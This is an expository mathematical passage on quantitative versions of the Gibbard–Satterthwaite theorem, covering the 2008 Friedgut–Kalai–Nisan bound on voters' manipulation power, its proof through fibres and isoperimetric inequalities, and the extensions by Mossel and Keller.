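Friedgut and colleagues circulated such a bound as a discussion paper in April 2008. It uses a quantity they call the *manipulation power* of voter i, written M_i. This is the probability that a new ballot for voter i is a manipulation when the profile and the new ballot are each drawn uniformly at random.

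In the nine-voter plurality election described at the beginning, the last voter ranks c, b, a, and a wins on the alphabetical tie-break. Two of the six possible ballots (b, a, c and b, c, a) would make b win, so a random ballot from this voter succeeds with probability 1/3. The other eight voters cannot manipulate at this profile. M_i is voter i's success probability averaged over all profiles.

> There is a constant C > 0 such that, for every ε > 0 and every number of voters n, any neutral voting rule on three candidates that is ε-far from every dictatorship satisfies M₁ + M₂ + … + M_n ≥ Cε².

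The proof derives this from Kalai's theorem on cycles and a combinatorial inequality. The rule that always elects voter 1's last choice counts as far from a dictatorship, but it is consistent with the theorem because voter 1 can often manipulate it. Voter 1 gains from any ballot that puts a different candidate last. A random ballot does this with probability 2/3, so M₁ alone is 2/3.

Suppose we pick a voter at random and replace their ballot with a random one. The probability that this is a successful manipulation is the average of the M_i, so it is at least Cε²/n. A manipulation can succeed only at a manipulable profile, so **at least a fraction Cε²/n of all profiles is manipulable**. At least one voter also has manipulation power of Cε²/n or more, because the largest M_i is at least the average.

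The sum also gives an upper bound on the share of manipulable profiles. Whenever a voter can manipulate, at least one of the six possible ballots succeeds, so a random ballot succeeds with probability at least 1/6. Voter i can therefore manipulate on at most a share 6M_i of profiles. Adding these bounds over all voters shows that the share of manipulable profiles is at most six times the sum.

Computer scientists call a probability non-negligible if it shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. For a fixed ε, Cε²/n is non-negligible, whereas the shares that Maus and colleagues found, such as n/3ⁿ, shrink exponentially. Their rules don't contradict the theorem because they are close to a dictatorship or favour one candidate. A neutral rule on three candidates can't favour one, since each candidate must win on exactly a third of the profiles.

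### Plurality and the size of the bound

We can compare the bound with the true figures for plurality, a familiar rule. We use voter 1's ballot to break ties so that the rule is neutral, though breaking ties alphabetically gives the same figures in a large electorate.

Call the winner w, the runner-up r and the third candidate t. As in the nine-voter election, the voters with an opportunity are those with the ranking t, r, w, who can help r by moving r to the top. (Supporters of r who prefer t to w may have an opportunity if all three candidates are nearly level, but that happens only on a share of profiles of order 1/n.) One extra vote makes r win in two situations:

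- r and w have equally many first places, and r lost the tie-break.
- r is one vote behind w and would win a tie-break.

To find the probability, consider the difference between the numbers of first places for a and b. Each voter adds 1, −1 or 0 to it with probability 1/3 each, so its variance is 2n/3. By the central limit theorem, the difference takes any given value close to zero with probability about 1/√(2π · 2n/3), or 0.489/√n. Two values allow a manipulation: 0, and whichever of 1 and −1 puts the loser of a tie-break one vote ahead. Candidate c must also be in third place, which is the case about half the time. Finally, there are three pairs of candidates that could be in the lead. The share of manipulable profiles is therefore about

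3 · 2 · ½ · 0.489/√n ≈ 1.47/√n.

A large electorate almost certainly contains a suitable voter with the ranking t, r, w. The share is 4.6 per cent for 1,000 voters and 0.15 per cent for a million.

Two published results agree with this calculation. In Pritchard and Wilson's tables, lots decide ties and forcing a tie counts as a success, so three values of the difference allow a manipulation instead of two, and the share is about 2.2/√n. For 150 voters this gives 18 per cent, compared with their exact figure of 16.8 per cent. The constant 1.47 also follows from a limit theorem in Pritchard and Wilson's *Asymptotics of the minimum manipulating coalition size for positional voting rules* (2009), which describes how the size of the smallest successful coalition behaves in large electorates.

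The manipulation power of a single voter is much smaller. At a manipulable profile, a given voter has the ranking t, r, w with probability about 1/6, and a random new ballot puts r first with probability 1/3. So

M_i ≈ 1.47/(18√n) ≈ 0.081/√n.

With 1,000 voters, a random voter's random ballot succeeds about once in 390 attempts. The sum of the M_i is about 0.081√n, or 2.6 for 1,000 voters. This sum is not a probability, so it can exceed 1.

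For plurality, then, the sum grows with the number of voters, while the theorem guarantees only a constant. No theorem could guarantee growth for every rule. Suppose a million people vote but only the first choices of voters 1, 2 and 3 count. The candidate with the most votes among those three wins, and if all three disagree, voter 1's choice wins.

The rule is neutral. It departs from voter 1's first choice when voters 2 and 3 share a different first choice, which has probability 1/3 · 2/3 = 2/9, and it is further from every other dictatorship. Voter 1 can never gain by lying. Voter 2 can gain only if all three first choices differ, which has probability 2/9, and voter 2 prefers voter 3's candidate to voter 1's, which is true half the time. To gain, voter 2 must then rank voter 3's candidate first, which a random ballot does with probability 1/3, so M₂ = 2/9 · 1/2 · 1/3 = 1/27. By symmetry,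 M₃ is the same, and all the other M_i are 0.

The sum is 2/27 whether there are three voters or a million, so the theorem has the right order in n, both for the sum and for the success rate of a randomly chosen voter. The example also shows that C can be at most 3/2, since Cε² must not exceed 2/27 when ε is 2/9. But manipulable profiles are common under this rule. They make up a sixth of the total, because at least one of voters 2 and 3 has a reason to lie in three quarters of the profiles where all three first choices differ.

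### The assumption of uniform votes

Friedgut and colleagues call the assumption of uniformly random votes "certainly unrealistic", but consider it the natural choice for proving a lower bound. They point out that no such theorem could hold for every distribution of votes. For any voting rule, we can choose a distribution that produces only profiles at which nobody can manipulate.

The bound carries over to some other distributions. If a distribution gives every profile at least δ times its uniform probability, then summing over the manipulable profiles shows that one of them occurs with probability at least δCε²/n. The lower bound on the probability that a random voter manipulates successfully with a random ballot is also multiplied by δ.

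A distribution meets this condition exactly when it is a mixture in which the votes are uniformly random with probability δ and otherwise follow an arbitrary distribution. If there is a one in ten chance that the votes follow impartial culture, the bound shrinks by a factor of ten.

Impartial anonymous culture also meets the condition, but with a δ that depends on n. The ratio of a profile's probability under this distribution to its probability under uniform votes is smallest when the voters divide evenly among the six rankings, which gives a δ of about 55/n^(5/2) for large n. The guaranteed share of manipulable profiles then falls to the order of 1/n^(7/2), which is a weak bound but not exponentially small.

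The argument fails for voters who act independently but lean slightly towards one candidate. Suppose each voter has the ranking a, b, c with probability 0.20 and each of the other five rankings with probability 0.16. A profile in which nobody ranks a, b, c then has only 0.96ⁿ times its uniform probability, so δ is exponentially small. A better method would not fix this, because manipulation really is rare under plurality with such voters. With a million of them, a leads each rival by about 40,000 first places, with a standard deviation of roughly 800, so the close results on which the 1.47/√n depends practically never occur.

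Pritchard and Wilson also relied on impartial culture in 2009 and defended it as a hard test for voting rules, because no candidate has an inherent advantage, so margins are narrow and manipulation is easier. They accepted the criticism that the model is somewhat unrealistic, and warned that manipulable profiles under another distribution may not look like those under impartial culture. The 2008 theorem is likewise best read as a statement about the number of manipulable profiles; how often real electorates produce them is an empirical question.

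### Three open problems

The 2008 paper lists three open problems, one of which is whether the bound on the largest M_i can be better than Cε²/n. Plurality rules out a constant bound, because all its M_i are of order 1/√n. The rule with three effective voters doesn't answer the question, because two of its voters have a large manipulation power, 1/27. Friedgut and colleagues still listed the problem as open in their 2011 article.

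A different rule shows there is little room for improvement. It has 4,375 voters, with voter 1 set aside and the others divided into 729 groups of six. The rule checks the groups in a fixed order and elects the first choice of the first group that agrees unanimously on one. If no group is unanimous, it elects voter 1's first choice. The rule is neutral, and some group is unanimous on 95 per cent of profiles, so its distance from the nearest dictatorship is about 0.63. Michael Ben-Or and Nathan Linial used similar groups in the 1980s to design yes/no votes in which every individual has very little influence.

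Voter 1 can never gain by lying. For a member of the first group, a random ballot succeeds only if four things happen together:

- The other five members have the same first choice, with probability 1/81.
- This voter ranks that candidate second, with probability 1/3.
- The candidate whom this voter ranks last would otherwise win, with probability 1/3.
- The new ballot puts the group's candidate first, with probability 1/3.

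The product is 1/2,187. Members of later groups have even less power, because an earlier group may already have decided the election. Under plurality with the same number of voters, each M_i is about 1/810.

The advantage over plurality grows with the electorate. With 3^s groups of s voters each, the largest M_i is s/(3(n − 1)), and s grows like the logarithm of n. The best possible lower bound on the largest M_i for neutral rules therefore lies between the orders 1/n and (log n)/n, so a better theorem could raise the known bound by at most a logarithmic factor.

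Another problem with the 2008 theorem is that it assumes neutrality, which the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not. The natural assumption would be that the rule is far from every dictatorship and from every rule with at most two possible winners. Neutral rules on three candidates satisfy the second part, but so do many rules that are not neutral, including plurality with alphabetical tie-breaking. When the number of voters is a multiple of three, no rule is both anonymous and neutral, so the 2008 theorem does not apply to any anonymous rule for such electorates.

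The theorem's other restriction is that it covers only three candidates. Friedgut, Kalai and Nisan could extend only parts of their proof to four or more. They conjectured that the theorem remains true, perhaps with a bound that decreases polynomially in the number of candidates, m. The computational question matters most in this case, because trying every ballot is trivial with three candidates but quickly becomes impractical as m grows. Mossel and Rácz eventually removed both restrictions, but with a much smaller bound.

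## The proof of the 2008 theorem

The 2008 theorem is about single voters who misstate their rankings under a voting rule, and its proof uses Kalai's theorem, which is about cycles under pairwise rules. Suppose that a neutral voting rule on three candidates has a small *total manipulation power* T = M₁ + … + M_n. Then the choice between a and b can depend only slightly on where the voters rank c, so the voting rule almost always agrees with a pairwise rule, and this pairwise rule rarely cycles. By Kalai's theorem, the pairwise rule is close to a dictatorship or a reversed dictatorship, and so is the voting rule.

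We start from the single voter, as Friedgut and colleagues did in their 2011 article. In 2008 they presented the argument in the opposite order, starting from Arrow's theorem. Feys (2015), in *Fourier Analysis for Social Choice*, calls the single-voter step the most tedious part of the proof and in some ways the most crucial.

The rule with three effective voters from the previous section, which we call the three-voter rule, is a good test case because we can compute every quantity exactly. Voter 1's first choice wins unless voters 2 and 3 agree on a different one. The rule's distance from the nearest dictatorship is 2/9, and T is 2/27.

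### Fibres

If we fix every voter's ranking of a and b, each voter can still place c above both, between them or below both. With n voters, this gives 3ⁿ profiles, which together form a *fibre*. There are 2ⁿ fibres, one for each combination of the voters' rankings of a and b. If we number the positions of c 0, 1 and 2 from top to bottom, each fibre becomes {0,1,2}ⁿ, the set of all lists of n such numbers.

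The last voter in the nine-voter plurality election ranks b above a. If the other eight ballots stay as they are, this voter has three options within the fibre:

| Position of c | Number | Ballot | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above both | 0 | c, b, a | a |
| Between them | 1 | b, c, a | b |
| Below both | 2 | b, a, c | b |

If a voting rule chose between a and b in the way a pairwise rule does, a and b could never both win within one fibre. Here they do. The *dependence on other candidates*, M^{a,b}, measures how common this is. Draw a profile uniformly at random, and then draw a second one uniformly from the same fibre. M^{a,b} is the probability that a wins at the first profile and b at the second. If A and B are the sets of profiles in a fibre at which a and b win, then M^{a,b} is the average over all fibres of

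(|A|/3ⁿ) · (|B|/3ⁿ).

Friedgut and colleagues compare this to a manipulation by the whole electorate, in which all voters try to replace a with b by redrawing their rankings while each keeps the same relative order of a and b. But no voter has to gain from the change, so a high M^{a,b} does not yet mean that anyone has a reason to lie.

For the three-voter rule, only the rankings of voters 1, 2 and 3 matter, which leaves eight fibres with 27 profiles each. If voter 1 and at least one of the other two rank a above b, then b cannot win, and the same holds with a and b exchanged. That covers six fibres. In the seventh, voter 1 ranks b above a, and voters 2 and 3 rank a above b. Candidate a wins there if neither voter 2 nor voter 3 puts c on top, which happens at 3 · 2 · 2 = 12 profiles. Candidate b wins if voter 1 has b first and exactly one of the others has c first, which happens at 2 · 4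 = 8 profiles. The eighth fibre is the mirror image, so

M^{a,b} = 2/8 · 12/27 · 8/27 = 8/243, or about 0.033.

Under a dictatorship, M^{a,b} is 0, since b never wins in a fibre where the dictator ranks a above b. M^{a,b} is also 0 under the rule that always elects voter 1's last choice, even though voter 1 can manipulate that rule most of the time. We deal with this exception at the end of the proof.

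Mossel credits Friedgut and his co-authors with the idea of dividing the profiles into fibres. The 2012 proof for any number of candidates also uses this idea.

### Lowering c on one ballot

Suppose one voter moves c down without changing the order of a and b, and the winner changes from a to another candidate t. Then one of the two ballots is a manipulation of the other.

The upper ballot is the one before the change, and the lower ballot is the one after it. If the upper ballot ranks t above a, a voter whose true preferences match it gains by submitting the lower ballot instead. The last voter in the table does this, getting b instead of a by moving c down.

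Otherwise the upper ballot ranks a above t. Then the lower ballot does too, because if t is b, the order of a and b has not changed, and if t is c, the voter has only moved c further down. A voter whose true ranking is the lower one therefore prefers a to t, and can get a elected by submitting the upper ballot. Under the Borda count, for example, a voter with the ranking a, b, c may be able to get a elected by submitting a, c, b, which moves b down one place.

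By symmetry, the same argument works when the winner changes from b to another candidate. It does not work when moving c down makes c lose. If c wins under the ballot c, a, b and a wins under a, c, b, then in both cases an honest vote elects whichever of the two the voter prefers. The proof therefore uses only changes that make a or b lose.

We can picture each fibre as a network with an edge from one profile to another if a single voter moves c down, from 0 to 1, from 1 to 2 or from 0 to 2. A *boundary edge* of A is an edge that starts in A and ends outside it. We write ∂A for the set of these edges and define ∂B in the same way. Every boundary edge of A or B gives at least one manipulation pair, and different edges give different pairs.

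There are 6ⁿ profiles and six possible new ballots for voter i, so M_i is the number of voter i's manipulation pairs divided by 6ⁿ⁺¹. (Here we count a pair by its profile and its new ballot.) Adding up over all voters, we find that T is at least the number of boundary edges in all fibres divided by 6ⁿ⁺¹. Since 6ⁿ = 2ⁿ · 3ⁿ, we can also write this as

T ≥ 1/6 · the average over all fibres of (|∂A| + |∂B|)/3ⁿ.

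For the three-voter rule, this count gives the exact value of T. In the fibre where a wins at 12 profiles and b at 8, A has no boundary edges. At each of the eight profiles in B, voter 2 or voter 3 ranks c first and can lower it in two ways, either of which makes a the winner, so B has 16 boundary edges. The mirror-image fibre also has 16 and the other six have none. The total is therefore 32 for the pair a and b, and 96 for all three pairs. Dividing by 6⁴ = 1,296 gives T = 2/27.

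### The boundary inequality

We now have a lower bound on T in terms of boundary edges and a formula for M^{a,b} in terms of the sizes of A and B. The following inequality connects them.

> If A and B are disjoint subsets of {0,1,2}ⁿ, then |∂A| + |∂B| ≥ |A| · |B| / 3ⁿ.

An isoperimetric inequality gives a lower bound on the size of a set's boundary in terms of the size of the set. This one is *directed* because it counts only edges that lead to higher numbers.

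No such bound could hold for a single set. Call a set *increasing* if raising a coordinate never leads out of it. An increasing set has no boundary edges, however large it is. But every non-empty increasing set contains the point (2, 2, …, 2), the profile at which everyone ranks c last. Two disjoint non-empty sets therefore cannot both be increasing, so at least one has a boundary edge. The proof bounds the number of boundary edges by making both sets increasing and checking how much they then overlap.

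**Shifting.** Choose a voter and hold everyone else's position fixed. This leaves a line of three points, 0, 1 and 2. If A contains some of them, we replace them with the same number of points as high up as possible, and we do this on every line in that voter's direction. Four of the eight possible cases change:

| Points of A on the line | After shifting | New points | Boundary edges before |
|---|---|---|---|
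| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 and 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 and 2 | 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 |

The size of A stays the same, and the number of new points is at most the number of boundary edges in that voter's direction. Afterwards, no boundary edges remain in that direction.

We then repeat the procedure for each remaining voter in turn. For this to work, shifting in voter i's direction must not increase the number of boundary edges in the direction of any other voter j. Friedgut and colleagues leave this as a routine check, which we include here. Fix the positions of all voters except i and j, and take two positions s < t for voter j. Let P be the set of voter i's positions that belong to A when voter j is at s, and let Q be the corresponding set when voter j is at t. The boundary edges from s to t correspond to the positions in P but not in Q, so there are at least |P| − |Q| of them.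 After the shift, P and Q both consist of the highest positions, so one contains the other. The number of boundary edges is then exactly |P| − |Q|, or 0 if Q is at least as large as P, so the shift cannot have increased it.

Later shifts therefore do not bring back the boundary edges we have removed in one direction. After n shifts we have an increasing set A′ of the same size as A. Each shift adds at most as many new points as A originally had boundary edges in that direction, so A′ contains at most |∂A| points that were not in A. In the same way we get an increasing set B′ with at most |∂B| points that were not in B.

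**Harris's inequality.** Theodore Harris proved in 1960 that increasing sets are positively correlated. If we choose a point of {0,1,2}ⁿ at random, learning that it belongs to one increasing set can only raise the probability that it belongs to another, because both sets favour points with high coordinates. In numbers,

|A′ ∩ B′|/3ⁿ ≥ |A′|/3ⁿ · |B′|/3ⁿ.

We prove this by induction on n. For n = 1, one of the two sets contains the other, so their intersection is the smaller set, whose share is at least the product of the two shares.

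For larger n, we divide the points into three layers according to the last coordinate t. Let α(t) and β(t) be the shares of layer t that belong to A′ and B′. By the induction hypothesis, the intersection has a share of at least α(t)β(t) in that layer. Since both sets are increasing, α(t) and β(t) grow with t, so

(α(s) − α(t)) · (β(s) − β(t)) ≥ 0

for any two layers s and t. If we choose s and t independently at random and average this inequality, we find that the average of α(t)β(t) is at least the average of α(t) times the average of β(t), which is what we need.

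A and B have no point in common, so every point in both A′ and B′ is new in at least one of them. There are at most |∂A| + |∂B| new points, so the overlap of A′ and B′ has at most that many points. Shifting did not change the sizes of the sets, so by Harris's inequality the overlap has at least |A| · |B| / 3ⁿ points. Together these bounds give the boundary inequality, |∂A| + |∂B| ≥ |A| · |B| / 3ⁿ.

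In the seventh fibre of the three-voter rule, A is already increasing, and shifting B creates 6 new points, all in A. The boundary inequality gives at least 12 · 8/27, or about 3.6, boundary edges, and there are 16. The two sides are closer when A is the set of points whose first coordinate is 1 or 2 and B is the set of points whose first coordinate is 0. The left side is then three times the right side, however many voters there are, so an inequality of this form could be stronger by at most a factor of 3.

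If we divide both sides of the inequality by 3ⁿ and average over all fibres, the right side becomes M^{a,b} and the left side is at most 6T:

M^{a,b} ≤ 6T.

This inequality holds for every voting rule on three candidates, neutral or not. It implies that if all voters together can often change the winner from a to b by changing only where they rank c, then single voters can often manipulate. For plurality the inequality is very loose, because M^{a,b} is a probability, and so at most 1, while T grows like √n.

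The argument depends on the fact that only one candidate can move within a fibre, which is no longer true with four candidates.

### From winners to pairwise comparisons

We next turn the voting rule into a pairwise rule. At a given profile, we rank a above b if a wins at more profiles in that profile's fibre than b does. This comparison depends only on the voters' rankings of a and b, because these determine the fibre, so the pairwise rule satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives.

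If a and b win equally often in a fibre, the 2008 paper breaks the tie by a majority vote between a and b, leaving out voter 1 if the number of voters is even. The 2011 article uses the ranking of one fixed voter instead. Both methods treat the candidates alike, so the pairwise rule is neutral if the voting rule is. In that case, the pairwise rule uses the same odd function f for all three pairs, as Kalai's theorem requires.

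For the three-voter rule, in the fibre where voters 2 and 3 rank a above b and voter 1 does not, a has 12 victories and b has 8, so the pairwise rule puts a above b. In the six fibres where only one of a and b can win, at least two of the three voters prefer that candidate. The pairwise rule is therefore simple majority voting among voters 1, 2 and 3.

Friedgut and colleagues call a profile a *minority preference* on a and b if the voting rule elects one of them but the pairwise rule ranks the other higher. Such a profile belongs to the smaller of the sets A and B in its fibre. A profile is a minority preference if it is a minority preference on at least one pair of candidates.

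If a profile is not a minority preference, the pairwise rule ranks the elected candidate above both of the others, so there is no cycle. Cycles can therefore occur only at minority preferences, and we need to show that minority preferences are rare.

Let p_a and p_b be the shares of a fibre at which a and b win, and let μ be the smaller of the two. The probability N^{a,b} that a random profile is a minority preference on a and b is the average of μ over all fibres, whereas M^{a,b} is the average of p_a · p_b. Since both factors are at least μ,

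M^{a,b} ≥ average of μ² ≥ (average of μ)² = (N^{a,b})².

The second inequality is a case of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality: the average of a square is never less than the square of the average. We get N^{a,b} ≤ √M^{a,b}. Adding up the three pairs of candidates and using M^{a,b} ≤ 6T gives

Pr[cycle] ≤ Pr[minority preference] ≤ √M^{a,b} + √M^{b,c} + √M^{c,a} ≤ 3√(6T).

Under the three-voter rule, the minority preferences are exactly the manipulable profiles. These make up a sixth of all profiles, and a third of them have a cycle.

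The square root in this bound produces the ε² in the theorem. We need the root because of fibres in which c wins almost everywhere, where p_a and p_b can both be small and their product much smaller than either. If c could never win, p_a and p_b would add up to 1, so the larger would be at least 1/2 and μ ≤ 2p_a · p_b would hold without a root.

Mossel describes an argument by Nisan that benefits from this. Nisan starts from a rule that returns a full ranking of the candidates instead of one winner, so for every profile the rule ranks either a above b or b above a. Suppose that redrawing a profile within its fibre changes this order with probability at most η. Then the pairwise rule that follows the majority in each fibre disagrees with the original ranking of a and b with probability at most η.

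We can also go back from pairwise rules to voting rules. Given a pairwise rule that has no pairwise winner with probability δ, we define a voting rule that elects the pairwise winner if there is one and voter 1's favourite otherwise. If a wins at one profile of a fibre and b at another, at least one of the two has no pairwise winner, because the pairwise rule ranks a and b the same way throughout the fibre. Hence M^{a,b} ≤ 2δ. For majority voting in a large electorate, δ is about 0.088, so M^{a,b} is at most about 0.18. If cycles are rare, then, the choice between a and b depends little on the other candidates, and the bound in this direction is linear in δ, with no square root.

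### Applying Kalai's bound

So far the proof has used only counting, Harris's inequality and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Fourier analysis is needed only to prove the quantitative Arrow theorem, which we can use without going through its proof. If such a theorem shows that our pairwise rule cycles with probability at least g, then 3√(6T) ≥ g, and so T ≥ g²/54. For neutral rules, Kalai's bound gives a g proportional to the distance ε from a dictatorship, so T is at least a constant times ε².

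To get an explicit constant, let d be the distance of f from the nearest function that copies or reverses one voter's sign, and let q be the probability of a minority preference. Kalai's theorem with the constant 1/14 implies that the pairwise rule cycles with probability at least d/14. It also cycles with probability at most q, so d ≤ 14q.

Suppose first that the nearest function copies voter i. For each pair of candidates, the pairwise rule disagrees with voter i on a share d of profiles. On all but a share 3d, it therefore agrees with voter i about all three pairs, and voter i's favourite is the pairwise winner. The voting rule elects this candidate unless the profile is a minority preference. Its distance from the dictatorship of voter i is thus at most

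3d + q ≤ 43q ≤ 129√(6T).

If the voting rule is ε-far from every dictatorship, the right side must be at least ε. Squaring gives T ≥ ε²/99,846.

The table compares each bound in this chain with the true value for the three-voter rule. We compute each bound from the true values in the rows above it, so we can see how much each step loses.

| Quantity | Upper bound | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on other candidates, M^{a,b} | 6T = 0.444 | 0.033 |
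| Minority preferences on one pair, N^{a,b} | √M^{a,b} = 0.181 | 0.074 |
| All minority preferences, q | 3N^{a,b} = 0.222 | 0.167 |
| Cycles | q = 0.167 | 0.056 |
| Distance of f from one voter's sign, d | 14 · Pr[cycle] = 0.778 | 0.250 |
| Distance of the voting rule from a dictatorship | 3d + q = 0.917 | 0.222 |

The largest loss, a factor of about 13, occurs in the passage from single voters to fibres.

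### Rules close to a reversed dictatorship

The nearest function may also reverse voter i's sign. By the same reasoning, the voting rule then elects voter i's last choice on all but a share η ≤ 43q of profiles. Such a rule is far from every dictatorship, so the distance gives no contradiction. The 2008 paper does not discuss this case separately. Friedgut and colleagues settled it in a footnote to their 2011 article, pointing out that voter i can clearly manipulate such a rule.

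We can put a number on this. Draw a random profile and a random new ballot for voter i. The profile with the new ballot in place of the old one is also uniformly random. With probability at least 1 − 2η, the rule therefore elects the last choice on voter i's honest ballot before the change and the last choice on the new ballot after it. The two ballots have different last choices with probability 2/3. When both things happen, voter i has replaced the worst candidate with a better one, so

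T ≥ M_i ≥ 2/3 − 2η ≥ 2/3 − 258√(6T).

If T were below one millionth, the right side would be more than 0.03, which is a contradiction, so T is at least one millionth in this case. Since ε is at most 1, the inequality T ≥ Cε² holds with C = 10⁻⁶ whether the nearest function copies a voter or reverses one, which proves the theorem.

A more careful count would improve this constant, but the bound would remain far below the true values for familiar rules. For plurality with 1,000 voters, the present bound gives only that T is at least 0.0000004, while the true value is about 2.6.

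The square may also be unnecessary. We can extend the three-voter rule by letting voter 1 decide unless a fixed group of k other voters all share the same first choice, in which case that candidate wins. The distance from the nearest dictatorship is then ε = 2/3ᵏ, which we can make as small as we like by increasing k. Each member of the group has a manipulation power of 1/3ᵏ⁺¹, by the same calculation as for k = 2, so the total manipulation power is T = k/3ᵏ⁺¹ = kε/6, which is at least ε/3 for k ≥ 2. With a group of ten, ε is about 0.00003 and T about 0.00006, while ε² is about a billionth.

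## Three candidates without equal treatment of candidates (2009–2011)

The 2008 proof relies on neutrality when it applies Kalai's theorem, which covers only pairwise rules that treat the candidates alike or are at least balanced. The earlier steps, from single voters to a pairwise rule with few cycles, work for every voting rule on three candidates. Extending the 2008 theorem to non-neutral rules, such as plurality with alphabetical tie-breaking, required a quantitative Arrow theorem for arbitrary pairwise rules. Elchanan Mossel proved one in 2009, Nathan Keller improved its bound in 2010, and Keller then joined Friedgut, Kalai and Nisan to extend the manipulation theorem.

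### Pairwise rules that favour a candidate

Without neutrality, the functions f (for "a over b"), g ("b over c") and h ("c over a") may differ, and each may return one sign more often than the other. Kalai's argument relies on none of the averages E[f(x)g(y)], E[g(y)h(z)] and E[h(z)f(x)] falling below −1/3, which holds for balanced functions, but unbalanced functions can give lower averages. For example, if f always returns a plus and h always returns a minus, a beats both rivals at every profile. Then E[h(z)f(x)] is −1, the other two averages cancel, and the probability of a cycle is 0 whatever g is. So we cannot infer anything about the Fourier coefficients of g from the absence of cycles.

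Such rules can look ordinary. Suppose 1,001 people vote, a is the status quo, and the rule puts b or c above a only if at least 60 per cent of the voters do. The rule compares b with c by simple majority. Under impartial culture, each of b and c reaches 60 per cent against a on less than one profile in a billion. A cycle requires a to lose to b or c, so cycles almost never occur, even though no voter is close to being a dictator.

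A general theorem therefore has to measure the distance from all the rules without cycles. Robert Wilson partially described these rules in 1972, for voters who may rank candidates as equal, and Mossel completed the list for strict rankings. For three candidates, the list contains only dictatorships, reversed dictatorships, and rules that always put a particular candidate first or always put a particular candidate last. Filmus (2025), in *Aggregation of evaluations without unanimity*, describes the rules that fix a candidate's place as those for which one of f, g and h is always plus, another is always minus, and the third is arbitrary. With more candidates, a rule without cycles divides them into blocks and ranks the blocks in a fixed order. Within a block of three or more, it copies or reverses one voter's ranking, and within a block of two it may use any function.

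### Mossel's theorem and reverse hypercontractivity

The distance between two pairwise rules is the share of profiles at which they disagree on at least one pair.

> For every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that, for every number of voters, every pairwise rule on three candidates that is ε-far from every rule without cycles produces a cycle with probability at least δ. We can take δ = exp(−C/ε²¹) for some constant C.

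Mossel's proof turns Arrow's theorem into a statement about probabilities. In the short proof of Arrow's theorem given earlier, a cycle arises if one voter can change the verdict on a and b and a different voter can change the verdict on b and c. Mossel's proof has to rule out the possibility that each voter often has such an opportunity but the two rarely have one at the same time.

The *influence* of voter i on f is the probability that reversing voter i's sign changes f(x) when x is uniformly random. In a majority vote among three voters, each voter has influence 1/2. Suppose voter 1 has influence at least η on f, and voter 2 has influence at least η on g. Let B₁ be the set of sign lists x at which voter 1 can change f(x), and B₂ the set of lists y at which voter 2 can change g(y). Each set has probability at least η, but x and y are correlated because they come from the same rankings.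 The following lemma, which Mossel derived from a 1982 inequality of Christer Borell, gives a lower bound on the probability that x is in B₁ and y is in B₂.

> Let x and y be uniformly random lists of signs. Suppose the pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) are independent of one another and the correlation within each pair is between −ρ and ρ, where 0 ≤ ρ < 1. If the sets B₁ and B₂ each have probability at least η, then x is in B₁ and y is in B₂ with probability at least η^(2/(1−ρ)).

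This probability would be at least η² if x and y were independent, but it could be 0 if they were identical, because B₁ and B₂ might be disjoint. Under impartial culture ρ is 1/3, so the exponent is 3. If B₁ and B₂ each contain a tenth of all lists, the probability is therefore at least 1/1000, compared with 1/100 for independent lists. This bound does not depend on the number of voters.

The lemma is a form of *reverse hypercontractivity*. The function that is 1 on B₂ and 0 elsewhere can be smoothed by replacing its value at each x with its average over the lists y correlated with x. Ordinary hypercontractivity limits how high the smoothed function's peaks can be, while Borell's inequality limits the size of the set where it is close to 0. The smoothed function therefore cannot be negligible throughout a set as large as B₁. Borell's inequality covers positive correlations, and Mossel reduced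 negative ones to this case by reversing signs.

Both voters can therefore change their respective verdicts in at least a fraction η³ of profiles. If we fix the other voters' rankings from such a profile, Arrow's argument gives rankings for voters 1 and 2 that produce a cycle. These two voters have 36 possible pairs of rankings, so the rule cycles with probability at least η³/36. For majority voting among three voters, this bound is 1/288 and the actual probability is 1/18.

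### Voters with little influence

The argument fails for rules under which no voter has much influence, such as majority voting in a large electorate. For these, Mossel used a strong form of the "Majority Is Stablest" theorem, which applies whenever no voter has more than a tiny influence on two or more of the three functions. In that case, the average of f(x)g(y) cannot be much lower than it would be for *threshold functions* that return a plus as often as f and g do. A threshold function returns a plus if the number of plus signs reaches a fixed level. The probability of a cycle depends only on three such averages, so it cannot be much lower than it would be for three threshold functions.

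In a large electorate, the vote margins for the three pairs of candidates behave like normally distributed variables, any two of which have correlation −1/3. Mossel proved a version of Arrow's theorem for such variables. This version has no exception for dictators, because a single voter has a negligible effect on a margin. If each candidate has probability at most 1 − ε of being ranked first and at most 1 − ε of being ranked last, a cycle has probability at least (ε/2)¹⁸.

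To see where this bound comes from, suppose f nearly always returns a plus. Then g and h must each return a plus with probability at least ε/2, since otherwise one candidate would nearly always be first or last. By the lemma for normal variables, both return a plus with probability at least (ε/2)³. We then apply the lemma again to this event and the event that f returns a plus. The correlation is now at most 1/√3, so an exponent of 6 is enough, and all three return a plus with probability at least (ε/2)¹⁸.

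The remaining case is a rule under which one voter noticeably influences at least two pairs and nobody else influences any pair much. Fixing that voter's ranking in each of the six possible ways gives six rules for the other voters. If one of these six often produces cycles, so does the original rule. Otherwise each of them nearly always puts a particular candidate first or last, and changing a few of the original rule's verdicts turns it into a rule without cycles.

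The bounds so far are powers of η or ε, but δ is exponentially small. This is because the comparison with threshold functions has a small error only if influences are below roughly exp(−1/ε²⁰), ignoring logarithmic factors. Any voter whose influence is above this level counts as influential, so the η in the bound η³/36 has to be that small. The exponent 21 is large enough to cover the logarithmic factors.

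Mossel also gave a version that avoids the comparison. If every voter's influence on f is at most ε/n, then f is within distance 2ε of a constant function. We can therefore call a voter influential from ε/n upwards and use only the lemma. For distances ε up to about 0.03, the resulting probability of a cycle is at least

ε³/(36,000n³).

This bound shrinks as the electorate grows, but the constant is explicit.

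### Keller's cubic bound

Mossel expected the true bound to be a fixed power of ε. Keller proved this in *A tight quantitative version of Arrow's impossibility theorem*, which shows that a pairwise rule on three candidates produces a cycle with probability at least cε³, for some constant c > 0, if the rule is ε-far from every rule that never produces a cycle.

The new part of the proof covers rules for which at least one of f, g and h is nearly constant. Keller rewrote Kalai's formula as the sum of two probabilities minus a third. Each is the probability that two correlated lists both land in certain sets. Reverse hypercontractivity bounds the first two from below, and ordinary hypercontractivity bounds the third from above. In one case, where h returns a minus on a small share s of profiles, the third probability is at most s^1.5 and one of the first two is at least about s^1.2, so the difference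 is positive when s is small.

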